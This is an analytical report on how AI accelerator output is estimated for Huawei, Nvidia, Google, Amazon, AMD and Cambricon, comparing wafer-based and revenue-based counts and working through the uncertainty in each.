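Huawei's share of the stockpile matters just as much, since every ten percentage points correspond to 130,000 910Cs. In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped about 60 percent of the accelerators from the five Chinese suppliers that TechNode lists. If it had held 60 percent of the stockpile instead of 80, it would have entered 2026 with enough for only 20,000 910Cs.

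The smuggling estimates are even weaker. Epoch AI starts with the unusually high revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumes the excess came from smuggled HBM sold at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result "highly speculative".

To estimate the supply of Chinese HBM, Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT would raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month in 2026. It assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate in December, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an accelerator. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter. Without them, Chinese HBM would be enough for nearly a million 950DTs.

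### Smaller dies on a less dense process

The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while those in the 910C are 665 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller to improve yield, because the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The table applies the defect density from the Kirin example, about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, to both chips.

| | 910C | Ascend 950 |
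|---|---|---|
| Die area | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Gross dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| Accelerators per wafer | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | 5.6 | 13 |

The smaller dies let SMIC make about 3.6 times as many accelerators from a wafer. Each has less computing power than a 910C, but the total computing power from a wafer still more than doubles. With the 0.1 defects per square centimetre that TSMC reported for N5 in 2020, the gain would be only about 50 percent, so the change helps Huawei more than it would help a TSMC customer.

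These yields are illustrative, because the 70 percent for the Kirin is an assumption. Huawei can presumably also sell some dies with faulty units switched off. But SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, its newest process in mass production, where defects may be more common.

At 51 dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80 percent, 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take about 52,000 wafers, or 8 percent of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity in 2026. Even if the true yield were half as high, the supply of logic dies would probably not limit production. But the capacity estimate covers all of SMIC's processes at 7 nm and below, and N+3 capacity could be much smaller than the total.

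Making dies smaller does not raise their transistor density, which Epoch AI puts at 113 million transistors per square millimetre for N+3 and 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. At N+3's density, the 950's two dies could hold at most 90 billion transistors, while Rubin has 336 billion on about twice the area. Rubin has nearly four times as many transistors but is 17.5 times as fast at 8 bits. The rest of the speed difference must come from design, clock speed and power.

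Epoch AI expects the twofold difference in density to last until at least 2030, because export controls keep SMIC from buying the lithography machines it would need. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be only about 20 percent denser than N+3.

### Computing capacity compared with Nvidia's

The Ascend 950 performs one quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, about half as many as an H100. The 910C doesn't support the same 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 at 16 bits, where it is about 0.79 times as fast. Multiplying by the units gives the 2026 total:

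| Chip | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| All | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 |

The number of chips Huawei produces rises by almost 90 percent from 2025 to 2026, but their total computing capacity rises by only about two-thirds, from 530,000 H100 equivalents, because Huawei's newer chip is weaker than its older one.

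Nvidia's estimated total of 23 million H100e is about 26 times Huawei's, because Nvidia makes about four times as many accelerators and each is 6.6 times as powerful. Even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Epoch AI puts Huawei's total at no more than 6 percent of Nvidia's. An error of several hundred thousand Ascends would therefore change this comparison very little, though it would considerably change the estimate of China's own computing supply.

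Without foreign or substitute memory, the gap is far wider. The 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide about 120,000 H100e, and Nvidia's chips provide nearly 200 times as much. Epoch AI separates this gap into two factors. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte.

Epoch AI expects the first factor to fall to 11 by 2028 as CXMT expands, and the second to rise to 9 as Nvidia's chips improve. Huawei would then make about a million H100e with Chinese HBM, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

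Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's by memory bandwidth than by arithmetic, because its chips lag less in bandwidth. The same 240,000 950DTs equal 1.4 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output by bandwidth, compared with 0.5 percent by arithmetic. But the 950PR and 950DT have equal weight in a count in H100e, although the 950PR moves only 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT moves 4.

### Production reports from 2026

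IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is the best recent test of these estimates. According to TechNode, Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in those six months, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent from a year earlier. Huawei's six-month total was about twice what SemiAnalysis had expected it to make in the whole year.

The count also fits Epoch AI's estimate fairly well. Huawei did not plan to launch the 950DT until the fourth quarter, so nearly all the shipments were presumably 910Cs and 950PRs. Epoch AI expects 1.18 million of those two chips in 2026, and the 572,000 shipped is 48 percent of that. But some of the shipped chips may have been left over from 2025, and IDC may count smaller Ascend products that Epoch AI leaves out.

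The 320,000 950DTs are less certain, because Huawei would have to finish them in the last months of the year. If they all slipped into 2027, Huawei's output for 2026 would be 1.18 million accelerators, or about 720,000 H100e.

Arámburo reported for Reuters in May, citing a Financial Times story, that Huawei expected about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, based on existing orders. Dividing that by 1.5 million accelerators gives $8,000 each, compared with about $9,400 in 2025. A lower average price is plausible if half the units are 950PRs with cheaper memory.

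Demand does not seem to limit these numbers. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September that it could not make enough chips. Huawei also brought its next generation forward. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third quarter for the 960PR.

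Huawei plans for the 960 to double the 950's performance, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process. If so, most of the gain would have to come from more silicon. At the defect density used above, a wafer would provide about 13 accelerators with four 400 square millimetre dies each, but only four accelerators with two 800 square millimetre dies each. Using more, smaller dies would save wafers but make packaging harder, and Bloomberg's sources already blamed part of the 910C's shortage on the difficulty of joining two dies.

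## Checking the counts against sales and company disclosures

Analysts can also estimate shipments by dividing a designer's accelerator revenue by the average price per accelerator. This method needs no wafer counts or yields, so it can test the physical estimates. It works well for Nvidia. Epoch AI's revenue model gives 6.8 million Hopper and Blackwell packages sold through October 2025, excluding the versions for China, and Nvidia's own figures come to 7 million. For Google, the method relies partly on the same die and memory figures as a physical estimate. It doesn't work for Amazon, because Amazon rents out its accelerators instead of selling them.

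### Nvidia's revenue divided by price

The calculation for each product is:

> units = revenue from the product ÷ average price

Nvidia reports its data-centre computing revenue every quarter, separately from networking. This revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, with a few percent coming from software and cloud services. If that share was 3 percent, hardware brought in about $99.2 billion.

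Nvidia discloses little about how much revenue came from each chip. Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the last quarter of the year, its first quarter of volume sales. Epoch AI estimates that the H20, the less powerful chip made for China, accounted for about 13 percent of sales. Nearly all the rest came from H100s and H200s. The table uses Epoch's price ranges and the geometric mean of each.

| Product | Revenue | Price range | Middle price | Units |
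|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.3 billion | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 | 2.67 million |
| H20 | $12.9 billion | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 | 1.06 million |
| B200 | $11.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 0.30 million |
| Total | $99.2 billion | | | 4.02 million |

The full model gives 3.84 million for calendar 2024, including the same 2.67 million H100s and H200s. The fiscal year ends almost a month later, when B200 sales were rising fast. The total would be 3.5 million with all three prices at the top of their ranges and 4.6 million with all three at the bottom.

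An error in the assumed product mix can also push the accelerator count and total computing capacity in opposite directions. Suppose $5 billion of the revenue assigned to the H100 and H200 really came from H20s. The count would rise by about 230,000 accelerators, because H20s are cheaper, but capacity would fall by about 116,000 H100e.

Nvidia doesn't report H100 and H200 sales separately. The two chips have the same peak speed, so the split doesn't affect a count in H100e, but it does affect estimates of memory use. A US export rule of January 2026 caps H200 exports to China at half of cumulative US sales, and Bloomberg reported that the cap could allow up to a million. Epoch AI infers from this a total of about 2 million H200s, which it treats as 1.3 million sold and 700,000 in stock. But if the cap depends on US sales alone, all 2 million were sold, and adding the stock means Nvidia made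 about 2.7 million.

### Servers, racks and undisclosed prices

Nvidia doesn't publish prices, and reports often mix the prices of single GPUs with those of complete servers. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole server about $270,000, or 38 percent more. If Nvidia sold every H100 in a server, dividing its revenue by the price of a single GPU would give a count up to 38 percent too high.

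The real error is much smaller, because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. According to one 2023 article, Nvidia's own H100 servers made up about 20 percent of its data-centre revenue. If those servers cost 38 percent more than the GPUs in them, the other parts would make up about 5.5 percent of that revenue, and ignoring them would inflate the GPU count by about 6 percent. Some of those parts count as networking, which reduces the error further.

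Reported prices vary twofold even for the H100, the best-documented chip. According to Epoch AI, CNBC wrote in March 2024 that analysts generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000, while the Financial Times quoted SemiAnalysis that September at $20,000 to $23,000. Timing explains some of the gap, since H100s were scarce in 2023 and Nvidia had reportedly cut prices by late 2024. SemiAnalysis also listed the same $24,000 price for the H100 and the H200, although the H200's extra memory adds about $1,000 to its cost, which would raise the price by about $4,000 at Nvidia's usual margin.

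Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia sells most of these accelerators in racks of 72. Estimates for a rack of B200s run from $2.6 million (HSBC) to $3.5 million (SemiAnalysis), or $36,000 to $49,000 per accelerator. These prices include networking equipment, which has to be deducted. Networking made up 18 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one recent quarter, which gives a rough upper limit for the deduction. Deducting 18 percent from SemiAnalysis's prices leaves $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch settled on $35,000 to $40,000, then widened the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

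An analyst can also estimate the price from the production cost. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so a gross margin of 75 to 80 percent implies a price of roughly $26,000 to $32,000. Epoch AI trusts this estimate less than the reported prices because nobody outside Nvidia knows the B200's margin. At $29,000, the middle of this range, the same revenue would imply nearly 30 percent more B200s than at the reported prices.

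### Testing the model against Nvidia's totals

In October 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave totals for Hopper and Blackwell, excluding China. Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs for $100 billion. His Blackwell total was 6 million GPUs, but he counted two per package, so it represents 3 million packages.

| Through October 2025 | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.0 million | 4.3 million | +8% |
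| Blackwell packages | 3.0 million | 2.54 million | −15% |
| All packages | 7.0 million | 6.84 million | −2% |
| Capacity (H100e) | 11.5 million | 10.7 million | −7% |

The capacity row counts each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. The model's total package count is more accurate than its count for either generation because the two errors partly cancel. An analyst who read the six million figure as a count of packages would have concluded that the model missed more than half of the Blackwells.

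The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks because the model is partly fitted to Nvidia's disclosure. In January 2026 Epoch AI found a bug in its code that had made prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing it raised the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch also raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count almost back to where it had started. Epoch reports no such adjustment for Blackwell, so the 15 percent miss there is better evidence of how well the method works without fitting.

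Rounding could explain the Hopper gap, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but it can't easily explain the Blackwell gap. The model's 2.54 million Blackwell packages contain 5.1 million dies, and Huang is unlikely to have rounded that up to 6 million.

A lower price would close the Blackwell gap. At Epoch AI's middle prices, the model's 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s brought in about $100 billion. The same revenue from 3 million packages would be about $33,000 each. That price is plausible, because HSBC analysts estimated $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU for B200s sold in pairs with a processor.

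Another possibility is that the model assigns too much revenue to Hopper. It gives Hopper about $126 billion, well above Huang's $100 billion. Moving $18 billion of that to Blackwell would make both counts match, at about $27,000 per Hopper and $39,000 per Blackwell, both within Epoch's price ranges. Epoch considers a misallocation possible but points out that Nvidia's comments on the split in 2025 were fairly specific. Server parts and cheaper cards such as the L40 could also account for some of the extra Hopper revenue.

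### Chips made but not yet sold

A wafer count and a sales count for the same quarter normally differ, even if both are exact. Epoch AI assumes a ten-week lag for logic, so it assigns 77 percent of the logic for one quarter's sales to the previous quarter. For packaging and memory, it assumes a lag of about eight weeks and assigns two-thirds to the previous quarter.

Amazon's Trainium2 shows the effect of the lag alone. Epoch estimates that Amazon received 335,000 chips in the last quarter of 2025 and projects 390,000 for the next quarter. On these assumptions, TSMC finished logic for about 377,000 chips in the last quarter of 2025 and used packaging capacity for about 372,000. Both figures are over 10 percent higher than that quarter's deliveries because deliveries were growing.

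Unsold stock can make the gap much larger. Nvidia sold about 350,000 H20s in the last quarter of 2024 and about as many in the next quarter. It was also building up stock that it could not sell after the US restricted the chip in April 2025. Epoch estimates that, of the H20s Nvidia later wrote off, 9 percent were finished in December 2024, 15 percent in January, 23 percent in February, 31 percent in March and 22 percent in April. If the logic dies were made about ten weeks earlier, those for 47 percent of the written-off chips date from the last quarter of 2024. That is 306,000 dies if the stock was 650,000 units.

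| H20s, fourth quarter of 2024 | Units |
|---|---|
| Sold in the quarter | 350,000 |
| Minus those with logic finished in the third quarter | −269,000 |
| Plus logic finished for sales in the first quarter of 2025 | +269,000 |
| Plus logic finished for chips that Nvidia wrote off | +306,000 |
| Logic finished in the quarter | 656,000 |

Sales were flat, so the lag adds as many chips as it removes, and the whole difference comes from the write-off. At 40 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 97 percent, the H20s sold that quarter used about 9,000 wafers, while TSMC finished about 17,000. Even with perfect data, an analyst would count 656,000 H20s from wafers but 350,000 from sales. The monthly split is an assumption. Epoch weights it towards early 2025 because H20s were still selling well in late 2024, so Nvidia probably had little old stock.

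Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of H20 inventory in its accounts. Because companies record inventory at what it cost to make, Epoch AI divided that amount by its estimate of the H20's production cost and got 600,000 to 700,000 units, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each. Separate reports gave the same number of unsold chips. Dividing by the selling price of about $12,000 would have given only about 160,000.

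The same approach works for ordinary inventory. In January 2026 Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods. These included about 700,000 H200s, reportedly intended for Chinese customers once exports were approved, which account for $2.4 billion at $3,480 each. If three-quarters of the remaining $6.4 billion was Blackwell GPUs, at about $7,500 each for a mix of B300s and B200s, Nvidia also had roughly 640,000 of those.

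Another $8.8 billion was work in process. Unfinished GPUs spend most of their time in packaging and final tests, so Epoch assumes that around 70 percent of them had already used packaging capacity and memory, and that the rest had used only logic. Epoch assigns nearly all of this work to the last quarter of 2025, which probably makes that quarter's figure slightly too high, because the stock was reported as of almost four weeks into 2026.

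If Nvidia sells its stock of 700,000 H200s in 2026, they will add to that year's sales but not to the wafers used that year, which will distort the count in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia completed 45 percent of these chips in the third quarter of 2025 and the rest in the other three quarters. It guessed these dates from H200 sales and the timing of the switch to Blackwell, and says they are very uncertain.

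The same problem arises with Rubin. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in November 2026 was $115.8 billion, including $20 billion from Vera Rubin systems. There is little evidence yet on what Nvidia charges for a Rubin. At $40,000 each, slightly less than the middle of Epoch's range for a B300, $20 billion would cover 500,000 Rubins, and at $60,000 it would cover 333,000. The difference between these counts is about 1.5 million H100e, measured by 8-bit speed. The true number could be lower than either if the revenue includes a lot of other equipment.

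Morgan Stanley's packaging figures implied 2.1 million Rubins in 2026, at least four times as many. Both figures could be right if TSMC packages most of the year's Rubins in the last few months and Nvidia sells them in 2027. But a count of 2026 sales that included all 2.1 million would almost certainly be too high.

### The TPU count depends on physical costs

Google buys TPUs from Broadcom, so Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue. In fiscal 2025 Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips. Around 65 percent of that, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators, and the rest came from networking. Google probably accounted for about $12 billion of the accelerator revenue. The evidence for Google's share is better for 2024 because Meta, the other main customer for these chips, disclosed its spending with Broadcom. Meta disclosed this because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's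 board.

The price per TPU is less certain. Google and Broadcom don't publish it, so Epoch adds up the cost of the logic dies, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's gross margin:

> price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

With a 60 percent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch considers margins from 50 to 65 percent plausible. A TPU v7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and about $14,300 at 65 percent, so uncertainty about the margin alone can change the count by more than 40 percent.

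| TPU | Estimated production cost | Median price to Google | Outside price estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–1,400 | $2,700 | $3,000 |
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $4,100 | $4,000 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $12,000 | $8,000, $12,000 and $13,000 |

The outside estimates support the model for the older chips. The $8,000 estimate for the v7 is hard to dismiss because it comes from the research firm whose prices for the other three closely match Epoch's. But it would leave Broadcom a margin of only 31 to 43 percent, and Broadcom's chief executive has firmly rejected a suggestion that margins on these chips were as low as 45 to 50 percent.

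The number of TPUs calculated from revenue depends even more on the mix of generations than on the price of each one. Broadcom's forecast for the quarter from February to April 2026 implied about $5.5 billion of TPU sales to Google. That would pay for about 455,000 v7s at $12,000 each, 680,000 v7s at $8,000, or 1.3 million v6es. Epoch AI estimates 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter of 2026, with a 90 percent range of 261,000 to 628,000, and about 70 percent of them are v7s.

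Epoch's TPU count combines the revenue and physical methods. Epoch estimates the cost of the logic dies from TSMC's wafer prices, the die size and an assumed yield. If the true yield is lower than assumed, each die costs more, so the estimated TPU price should be higher and the same revenue implies fewer TPUs. A count from wafers would also fall. An error in yield therefore moves both counts in the same direction and can make them agree when both are wrong.

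A wrong yield assumption would probably cause little shared error. Logic made up about 13 percent of the four US designers' component costs in 2025. If TPU costs break down similarly, getting a quarter fewer working dies from each wafer would raise a TPU's cost by about 4.5 percent and lower the revenue-based count by about 4 percent, while a wafer-based count would fall by 25 percent. Memory matters more because it made up 60 percent of costs. If memory were 10 percent more expensive than assumed, the TPU count would fall by nearly 6 percent, and a count based on the dollar value of memory supply would fall by about 9 percent.

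From 2026, Broadcom's TPU revenue will become a less reliable guide to Google's purchases, because Broadcom plans to sell TPUs directly to other customers, including Anthropic. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and says it will have to reconsider this.

### Amazon's disclosure and the Trainium2 revision

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on satellite images and company statements about two large data centres. On 5 February, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch cut its estimate to match.

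The error probably came from Epoch's guess at the share of all Trainium2s held in the two data centres, rather than from its estimate of the number of chips there. Epoch estimates that the sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2s running at the end of 2025. A later version of the calculation assumes that they held 70 to 85 percent of the Trainium2s used by Anthropic, Amazon's largest customer for them, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of the total. The midpoints of those ranges put 58 percent of all Trainium2s at the two sites, and the model's central estimate of the total is 1.9 million. Amazon's figure implies that the sites held about 74 percent, close to the most the assumptions allow.

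A forecast from the supply chain came much closer to Amazon's figure. Based on packaging allocations, Morgan Stanley expected in February 2025 that TSMC would produce about 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. In SemiAnalysis's data, production in 2025 was about four times that in 2024, which makes the two-year total about 1.4 million. The match is partly luck, since the forecast was nearly a year old when Amazon gave its figure, and packages are finished before they are delivered. But estimating from packaging doesn't require guessing where the chips end up.

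In Amazon's statement, "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number is for early February, not the end of December. Epoch AI suggests that these two issues add an error of perhaps 10 percent.

A later disclosure supports the lower number. In its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon reported landing more than 2.1 million AI chips in the previous twelve months, over half of them Trainium. Epoch's revised quarterly figures, including its projection for early 2026, add up to about 1.27 million Trainium2s in that period, or 60 percent of 2.1 million. Scaling those quarters up to match the old total of 2.5 million would give nearly 2.3 million Trainium2s, more than all the AI chips Amazon reported, including Nvidia's.

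The revision greatly reduced the estimate for Amazon but lowered the world total by only about 5 percent. It removed 1.1 million accelerators, equal to about 740,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published with the original estimate, put total capacity at more than 15 million H100e.

In Amazon's most recent disclosure, in October 2026, chief executive Andy Jassy said that the company's cloud division installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), or about 2.25 million a year. That is only slightly more than the 2.1 million reported in the spring, but capacity may have grown much faster if the newer chips are more powerful. The rate covers every make of accelerator, so we can't use it to update the Trainium count.

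Amazon's chip revenue is a poor check on Trainium shipments. The company says its chip business has passed $20 billion a year, but that includes Graviton processors and Nitro networking chips as well as Trainium. Dividing $20 billion by SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 per Trainium2 would give 5 million chips a year, more than double the number of AI chips of all makes that Amazon received.

### Choosing a method for each designer

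The revenue method works best for Nvidia, which reports computing revenue separately and has twice given totals that outsiders can compare with their own. It is harder to apply to AMD. The company said that its Instinct accelerators earned more than $5 billion in 2024, but for most quarters of 2025 outsiders have to guess Instinct's share of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that Instinct revenue was $0.8 to $1.3 billion in the second quarter of 2025. AMD's main new chip that quarter, the MI325X, sold for between $10,000 and $20,000. If AMD had sold only that chip, it could have shipped anywhere from 40,000 to 130,000 units.

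Cambricon publishes unit sales but not prices, so Epoch checks its unit count by calculating the average price it implies. Subtracting about 7,200 small embedded chips from the 117,436 units sold in 2025 leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. Dividing revenue by that number gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan, just below the reported market price of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Large customers probably get discounts, which would explain the difference, so the unit count looks sound. The 2024 figure is less certain because Epoch assumes that the number of Siyuan 590s sold equals the roughly 25,000 units of all kinds that Cambricon made that year. However, outside estimates of 25,000 to 26,000 support the figure.

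| Designer | Start from | Check against |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Revenue and reported prices | Announced totals, packaging wafers |
| AMD | Estimated revenue and prices | Packaging wafers |
| Google | Broadcom's revenue and modelled prices | Packaging wafers |
| Amazon | Announced totals | Packaging wafers, large data centres |
| Cambricon | Units in the annual report | Revenue and market prices |
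| Huawei | Logic dies and memory | Market researchers' shipment counts |

Packaging wafers are the most widely useful check, since they are available for all four US designers.

How much a second method adds depends on whether it can go wrong for the same reasons as the first. If two counts each have a typical error of the same size, and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

> typical error of the average = typical error of each × √((1 + r) ÷ 2)

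If two counts are each typically off by 20 percent and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by about 14 percent. That rises to about 17 percent if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 percent if both counts have the same error.

For Nvidia, errors in the two counts should be only weakly correlated. Errors in a revenue-based count come mainly from prices and product mix, while errors in a count from packaging wafers come mainly from TSMC's allocations and the number of packages per wafer. The two counts agreed closely for 2025, so the prices could be well off only if an unrelated error in the packaging figures happened to shift that count by a similar amount. The errors are more correlated for TPUs, because their modelled prices already include wafer, memory and packaging costs, so the same agreement should raise confidence less.

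## How uncertain the estimates are

Estimates of past accelerator sales are usually right to within a factor of about 1.5, while some forecasts made two years ahead have missed by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI gives 90 percent ranges for many of its sales figures, and most run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. Dean's forecast of world output was off by perhaps 10 to 20 percent for 2025, which is better than most forecasts, though its accuracy for 2026 depends on the number format.

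### Measurement, allocation and definition

A measurement error is a wrong value for an input, such as wafer price or die yield. An allocation error is putting something in the wrong category, such as counting Nvidia's Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, or counting wafers used for phone chips as accelerator wafers. A definition error is treating different things as the same, such as dies and packages, or chips made and chips sold.

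Measurement errors average out fully over many quarters or makers only if they are unrelated. Suppose each quarter's estimate has a 90 percent range of ×/÷ 1.5, meaning that the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5. If the errors are unrelated, the total for four equal quarters has a range of about ×/÷ 1.22. But analysts tend to use the same prices and yields all year. If the quarters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the annual range is ×/÷ 1.38, and adding more quarters can't bring it below ×/÷ 1.33. For example, Epoch AI's count of 3 nm wafers was higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, so the gap did not average out over the year.

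When an estimate assigns too much supply to one category and too little to another, the errors cancel only in a total that includes both categories and counts them equally. Epoch AI's Nvidia model, for example, overestimated Hoppers and underestimated Blackwells. Its total was off by only 2 percent in packages but by 7 percent in H100 equivalents, because each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s. If wafers used for phones were counted as accelerator wafers, the error would cancel only in a total for all of TSMC's customers.

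Definition errors don't shrink as the total covers more quarters. Someone who mistakes dies for packages will count twice as many B200s whether the total covers one quarter or ten. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that companies had bought 20 million H100e by the end of 2025 but were running only 16 million, assuming that chips take one quarter to install. Both figures could be right, because they count different things. A definition can also change a growth rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares the growth in its title with growth of 2.6 times in 8-bit capacity.

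### How errors multiply

A physical estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. If their errors are independent, the squared logarithms of their ranges add up:

> (ln F)² = (ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)² + …

Each f is the range of one input, expressed as a factor (1.3 for ×/÷ 1.3), and F is the range of the result. The table applies the formula to four inputs with illustrative 90 percent ranges.

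| Input | Range (×/÷) | Squared logarithm | Share of the total | Overall range if this input were exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers | 1.1 | 0.009 | 3% | 1.68 |
| Yield | 1.3 | 0.069 | 25% | 1.58 |
| Accelerators' share of wafers | 1.5 | 0.164 | 60% | 1.40 |
| Performance density | 1.2 | 0.033 | 12% | 1.64 |
| All four | 1.69 | 0.276 | 100% | – |

An estimate of 10 million H100e would have a range of 5.9 to 16.9 million. Multiplying the four ranges together would give a factor of 2.6 in either direction, which is too wide because the four inputs are unlikely to all be far off in the same direction.

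Improving the estimate of the accelerators' share would narrow the overall range by far the most. Halving its error on a log scale, from ×/÷ 1.5 to about ×/÷ 1.22, would reduce the overall range to ×/÷ 1.48. Knowing the exact number of wafers would barely help.

Estimating from revenue works well for Nvidia partly because the calculation doesn't need the accelerators' share of wafers. For the first quarter of 2022, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s, with a range of 113,423 to 191,482, or ×/÷ 1.3. Epoch AI assumes a price of $10,000 to $15,000, or ×/÷ 1.22, which would account for about 60 percent of the squared error. The range in H100e is proportionally the same because Epoch AI treats the A100's speed as certain.

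### When errors move together

If the errors in two inputs have correlation r, the formula needs another term, 2r × ln f₁ × ln f₂. The table shows this term's effect when the errors in yield and in the accelerators' share are correlated.

| Correlation between the two errors | Overall range (×/÷) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 1.28 |
| −0.5 | 1.51 |
| 0 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 2.01 |

Errors in the assumed yield and the share of wafers could be positively correlated if an analyst took both numbers from the same optimistic supplier. They are negatively correlated when the analyst works out the share from chip sales, because assuming too low a yield gives too many wafers and therefore too large a share. The two errors then offset each other when the numbers are multiplied. The narrower range that results is justified, but it reflects the quality of the sales figures, and the physical calculation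 adds no evidence.

The range for a total depends heavily on how the errors in its parts are correlated. Epoch AI's TPU estimate for the first quarter of 2026 is 232,000 to 399,000 v7s and 29,000 to 229,000 v6es, for a total of 261,000 to 628,000. The low and high ends of the total are the sums of the low and high ends for the two chips, as if both counts would be too high or too low together. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 310,000 to 570,000. For a given amount of TPU revenue, more v7s would also mean fewer v6es, so the published range for the total is probably too wide.

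### Epoch AI's Monte Carlo method

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on its components data, the ranges come from 10,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run repeats the whole calculation with a random value for every uncertain input, such as wafer price, die yield and packages per wafer. Those values are drawn from ranges that Epoch AI chose. In the four-input illustration above, one run might have 5 percent more wafers than expected, a 12 percent lower yield, a 20 percent higher share and a 3 percent higher density, giving a result 14 percent above the central estimate.

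The computer sorts the results of all the runs. The middle result is the median, and removing the lowest 500 and the highest 500 leaves the 90 percent range. More runs would hardly change this range, since random variation typically moves each end by less than 1 percent in the illustration.

The method can handle lopsided ranges, such as Epoch AI's range for the price of a 3 nm wafer, which extends $3,000 below the median but only $2,000 above it. It can also link inputs. For AMD's unsold chips, each run picks the shares finished in each of three quarters and scales them to total 100 percent, so a larger share for one quarter means smaller shares for the others.

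Annual totals are more certain than quarterly ones because many of the assumptions affect only how a total is divided between quarters. For example, Epoch AI assigns 30 percent of the memory that Nvidia had stockpiled by January 2026 to the third quarter of 2025 and 70 percent to the fourth. This implies that the four US designers used 92 percent of the world's HBM in the third quarter and 97 percent in the fourth. Splitting the memory equally would make both figures about 95 percent, which would remove the apparent tightening without changing the annual total.

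Some timing errors affect the annual total because they can move chips from one year to another. The *FAQ* gives a lag of 12 weeks between logic and sale, while the methodology page uses 10. For Trainium2, whose sales were growing steadily, the longer lag would raise the number of chips assigned to 2025 by about 2 percent.

The published ranges are sometimes too narrow, because a simulation accounts only for the kinds of error included in it. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Bernstein's chip counts, converted with the same performance figures, give only about 390,000, and the Commerce Department's would give even less. For Trainium2, a typical range of ×/÷ 1.5 around Epoch AI's first estimate would have had a lower bound of about 1.7 million chips, above the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed.

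### AI 2027's forecast against later estimates

In April 2025, Dean forecast that the world would produce 11 million H100e that year and have 18 million available at the end of the year. Epoch AI later estimated that the chip designers it covers sold "over 10M" in 2025 and about 20 million in total. Because "over 10M" is only a minimum, the forecast and the estimate for 2025 may not be as close as they look.

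The difference between the number of chips bought and the number running gives a better estimate. That difference is 4 million H100e, and if installation takes one quarter, those chips were sold in the last quarter of 2025. Quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 26 percent a quarter (You). At that rate, sales would have been 3.2 million in the third quarter, 2.5 million in the second and 2.0 million in the first, for a total of 11.7 million in 2025.

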